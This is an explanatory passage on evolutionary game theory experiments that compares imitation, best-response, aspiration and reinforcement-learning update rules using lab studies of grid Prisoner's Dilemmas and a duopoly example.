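The ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and colleagues noticed, without being able to explain it, that the distance of the rest point from an even split predicts the speeds as well as the standard equation does. The payoffs explain why. In all twelve games, payoff gaps respond equally strongly to the other population's choices, so the standard equation reduces to

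cycles per round = (11/2π) √(x(1 − x)y(1 − y)),

where x and y are the frequencies at the rest point. The equation's predictions differ between these games only because the rest points do. Something else that slows rotation near the edges, such as having only four people in a population, could produce the same ranking.

Six of the games are copies of the other six with constants added to some payoffs, which raises average payoffs but leaves the payoff gaps unchanged. The adjusted equation therefore predicts slower cycles in the copies, by about 12% on average, while the standard equation predicts no difference. Three of the six copies were slower and three were faster. This comparison doesn't favor the adjusted equation, although the differences are small relative to the noise.

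### Copying on a grid

Rotation shows that groups respond to payoffs, but people can respond to payoffs without copying anyone. Experimenters have tested copying mostly with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues assigned 400 students to groups of 16, each arranged on a virtual four-by-four grid. In each of 25 rounds, students chose whether to cooperate or defect against their four neighbors. A student earned €0.30 when both cooperated, €0.10 when both defected, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

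In the 15 groups with fixed neighbors, about 62% of choices initially matched those of the player with the highest payoff in the neighborhood. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as the share of choices due to imitation. That is too high, because a random choice between two options matches the best player half of the time. In the model that Traulsen and colleagues fitted, 24% of choices in the first round are copying and 76% are random. Half of the random choices match by chance, which gives 24% + 38% = 62%. By the last round, the random share falls to about 30%.

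Players also switched when they had no other strategy to copy. When all four neighbors had made the same choice as the player, cooperators switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. Someone who picks one of two strategies at random changes strategy half the time, so these rates correspond to a mutation rate of about one half. The rare-mutation formulas from the first section therefore don't apply to these groups.

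When neighbors had made different choices, the chance of switching rose with the payoff gap. The Fermi rule fitted best with a selection strength of 1.2 per euro. At this strength, a player would copy a neighbor who earned €0.50 more with probability 0.65, and one who earned €1 more with probability 0.77. Selection was weaker in the AI race experiment, where the best fit is about 0.5 per pound if the model used the game's own units.

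Many simulations of copying on a grid predict that cooperators survive in clusters if neighbors stay the same. In the experiment, cooperation started at about 70% and declined at the same pace whether neighbors were fixed or changed every round. The fitted model reproduces this because its many random choices break up the clusters.

### Apparent imitation

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, ran a larger version with 169 people on one 13-by-13 grid, each playing against eight neighbors. Over 70% of choices matched those of the best-paid neighbor. To estimate how many would match by chance, the researchers shuffled the players' positions a thousand times while keeping each person's sequence of choices. The shuffled data showed about as much apparent imitation as the real data. The Vienna experiment on sanctions had no such benchmark.

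*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* explains that such high rates arise because defection is almost always the best-paid choice in a neighborhood, so anyone who defects for any reason seems to be copying the most successful neighbor.

The 169 players responded more to their neighbors' choices than to their neighbors' earnings. After cooperating, players were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbors had cooperated. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate when their neighbors did, and perhaps slightly less. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. In the final part of the experiment, 91 players behaved this way, 69 always or mostly defected, and 9 always or mostly cooperated. Cooperation settled at around 20%. Simulated players who always copied their highest-earning neighbor ended up with either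 no cooperation or nearly full cooperation.

### Hiding what others earn

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested copying directly in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* by varying what players could see. Over 50 rounds on a four-by-four grid, 80 participants saw their neighbors' choices and earnings, and 64 saw only the choices. If people copy more successful neighbors, hiding earnings should make them react less to payoff differences.

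Information about earnings seems to have affected individual choices, even though average cooperation fell from about 50% to 30% in both treatments. The table shows the approximate probability of switching implied by the paper's regression.

| Payoff gap | Earnings hidden | Earnings visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points | 35% | 44% |

When earnings were hidden, people were still about 40% as sensitive to payoff gaps as when earnings were visible. They could have been reacting to their own low payoffs or to their neighbors' defection, which go together with large gaps. In an experiment where everyone sees earnings, researchers could mistake these reactions for copying.

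Grujić and Lenaerts note that people who see a richer neighbor might react emotionally instead of deliberately choosing to imitate. Their regression treats each decision as independent, although all the decisions come from 144 people in nine sessions. The p-values are therefore too small, and a replication with more sessions would be useful.

### One market, four outcomes

The update rule can determine a model's long-run outcome. In one example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 130 minus their combined output. At the Nash equilibrium, each makes 40 units, the price is 50, and each earns 1,600.

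If one firm raises its output to 48, the price falls to 42, and the firm earns 1,536 while its rival earns 1,280. Both earn less than before, but the rival loses more. A rival that copies whoever earned more will also make 48. As long as the price is above cost, the larger firm earns more, so output gradually rises to 60 each, where neither makes a profit.

A rival that uses *best response* chooses the output that earns it the most against the other firm's current output. If the other firm made 48, the rival would make 36. The other firm would then make 42, and the two would return to 40 each.

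Under an *aspiration* rule, people keep a strategy if its payoff reaches a level they consider good enough, and otherwise try another. If two firms each want a payoff of at least 1,700 and otherwise pick an output at random, they stop changing output only when both are satisfied, which requires each to produce between 23 and 37 units. They end up close to the output a cartel would choose, although neither firm intends to collude.

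| Update rule | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the more profitable rival | 60 | 0 |
| Best response | 40 | 1,600 |
| Aspiration of 1,700 | 23 to 37 | at least 1,700 |

Whom the firms copy also matters. A firm in another market of the same kind would see that raising output from 40 to 48 reduces profit from 1,600 to 1,536, and wouldn't copy the increase.

In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) let firms choose between copying and best response by comparing average past profits. In the example, both firms have long been copiers, each making 60 units. If one switches to best response by mistake, it makes 30 units and earns 900. The copier earns 1,800 in that period, but its long-run average is still close to zero, so best response looks like the better rule. When firms switch rules by mistake less often than they change output by mistake, the model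 has two long-run outcomes. Either all firms copy and the price falls to cost, or all use best response and settle at the Nash equilibrium. Ding and colleagues cite laboratory markets in which people used both rules, depending partly on the information they had.

*Reinforcement learning* means learning from the results of one's own actions. In a common version, Q-learning, a player keeps a score Q for each action in each situation. After every round, the player updates the score of the action just taken:

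new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + γ × the best score available next).

The player usually picks the action with the highest score. The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ sets how much future payoffs count. According to Zheng and colleagues, two such players cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they value both past experience and future payoffs, but defection can become the main behavior if they largely ignore past experience. They argue that reinforcement learning could reconcile theory with experiments, but most of the work they review simulates players instead of fitting the rule to human choices.

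Aspiration rules predict, without special assumptions, the experimental finding that fixed neighbors made no difference, though frequent random choices explain it equally well. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves that when selection is weak, the more common of two strategies is the one whose payoffs against the two strategies add up to more, whatever the network. In the game of Traulsen and colleagues, these sums are €0.50 for defection and €0.30 for cooperation, so defection should be more common on any grid. With copying rules, the network can reverse this result. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) describes the use of aspiration-based learning to model moody conditional cooperation too.

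Experiments can also reject a model's baseline rule. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, people could cooperate by paying 2 points to give a partner 4. They did so 78.6% of the time when this was their only game. When they played a second, less rewarding game at the same time, the rate was 60.5% with the same partner in both games and 62.4% with different partners. Some versions of the evolutionary model with biases in how people update their strategies had predicted that people would cooperate most with a single game, but the baseline version had not.

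### When the average behaves as if people copied

The replicator equation can describe a group in which nobody copies. Suppose a person chooses strategy 1 with probability x, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After each choice, the person becomes more likely to repeat it, by a small fraction θ times the payoff times the remaining distance to certainty. Choosing strategy 1, which happens with probability x, raises x by θf₁(1 − x) on average. Choosing strategy 2 lowers x by θf₂x. The expected change is therefore

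x · θf₁(1 − x) − (1 − x) · θf₂x = θx(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂),

which is the two-strategy replicator equation multiplied by θ. This person learns only from their own payoffs.

The result carries over to a group if the steps are small enough for luck to average out and if people have similar habits. If they differ, the equation overstates the speed of change. Let X be the average of x across the group and V its variance. When everyone faces the same payoffs, the average changes at the rate

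θ(f₁ − f₂)[X(1 − X) − V].

If everyone has x = 0.5, the bracket is 0.25. If half the group has x = 0.1 and the other half has x = 0.9, the bracket is 0.09, so the group changes nearly three times as slowly although its average x is the same. People who never change their behavior are an extreme case. In the final part of the experiment with 169 players, 33 always defected and 6 always cooperated.

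Other learning rules share only some of the replicator equation's predictions. Rules that make strategies with higher payoffs more common generally predict the same direction for a cycle, which may be why the rock-paper-scissors experiments support evolutionary models so well. Their predictions differ on the size of the cycle, how fast a rare strategy spreads and, in the example with two firms, the final price.

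The rules also lead to different predictions about what an institution can achieve by controlling information. If loan applicants copy successful fakers, a bank could slow the spread of faking by making it harder to find out who succeeded, but this would have no effect if applicants learn only from their own results. Before relying on such a measure, the bank could run a test like that of Grujić and Lenaerts, showing some participants what others gained and hiding it from the rest.
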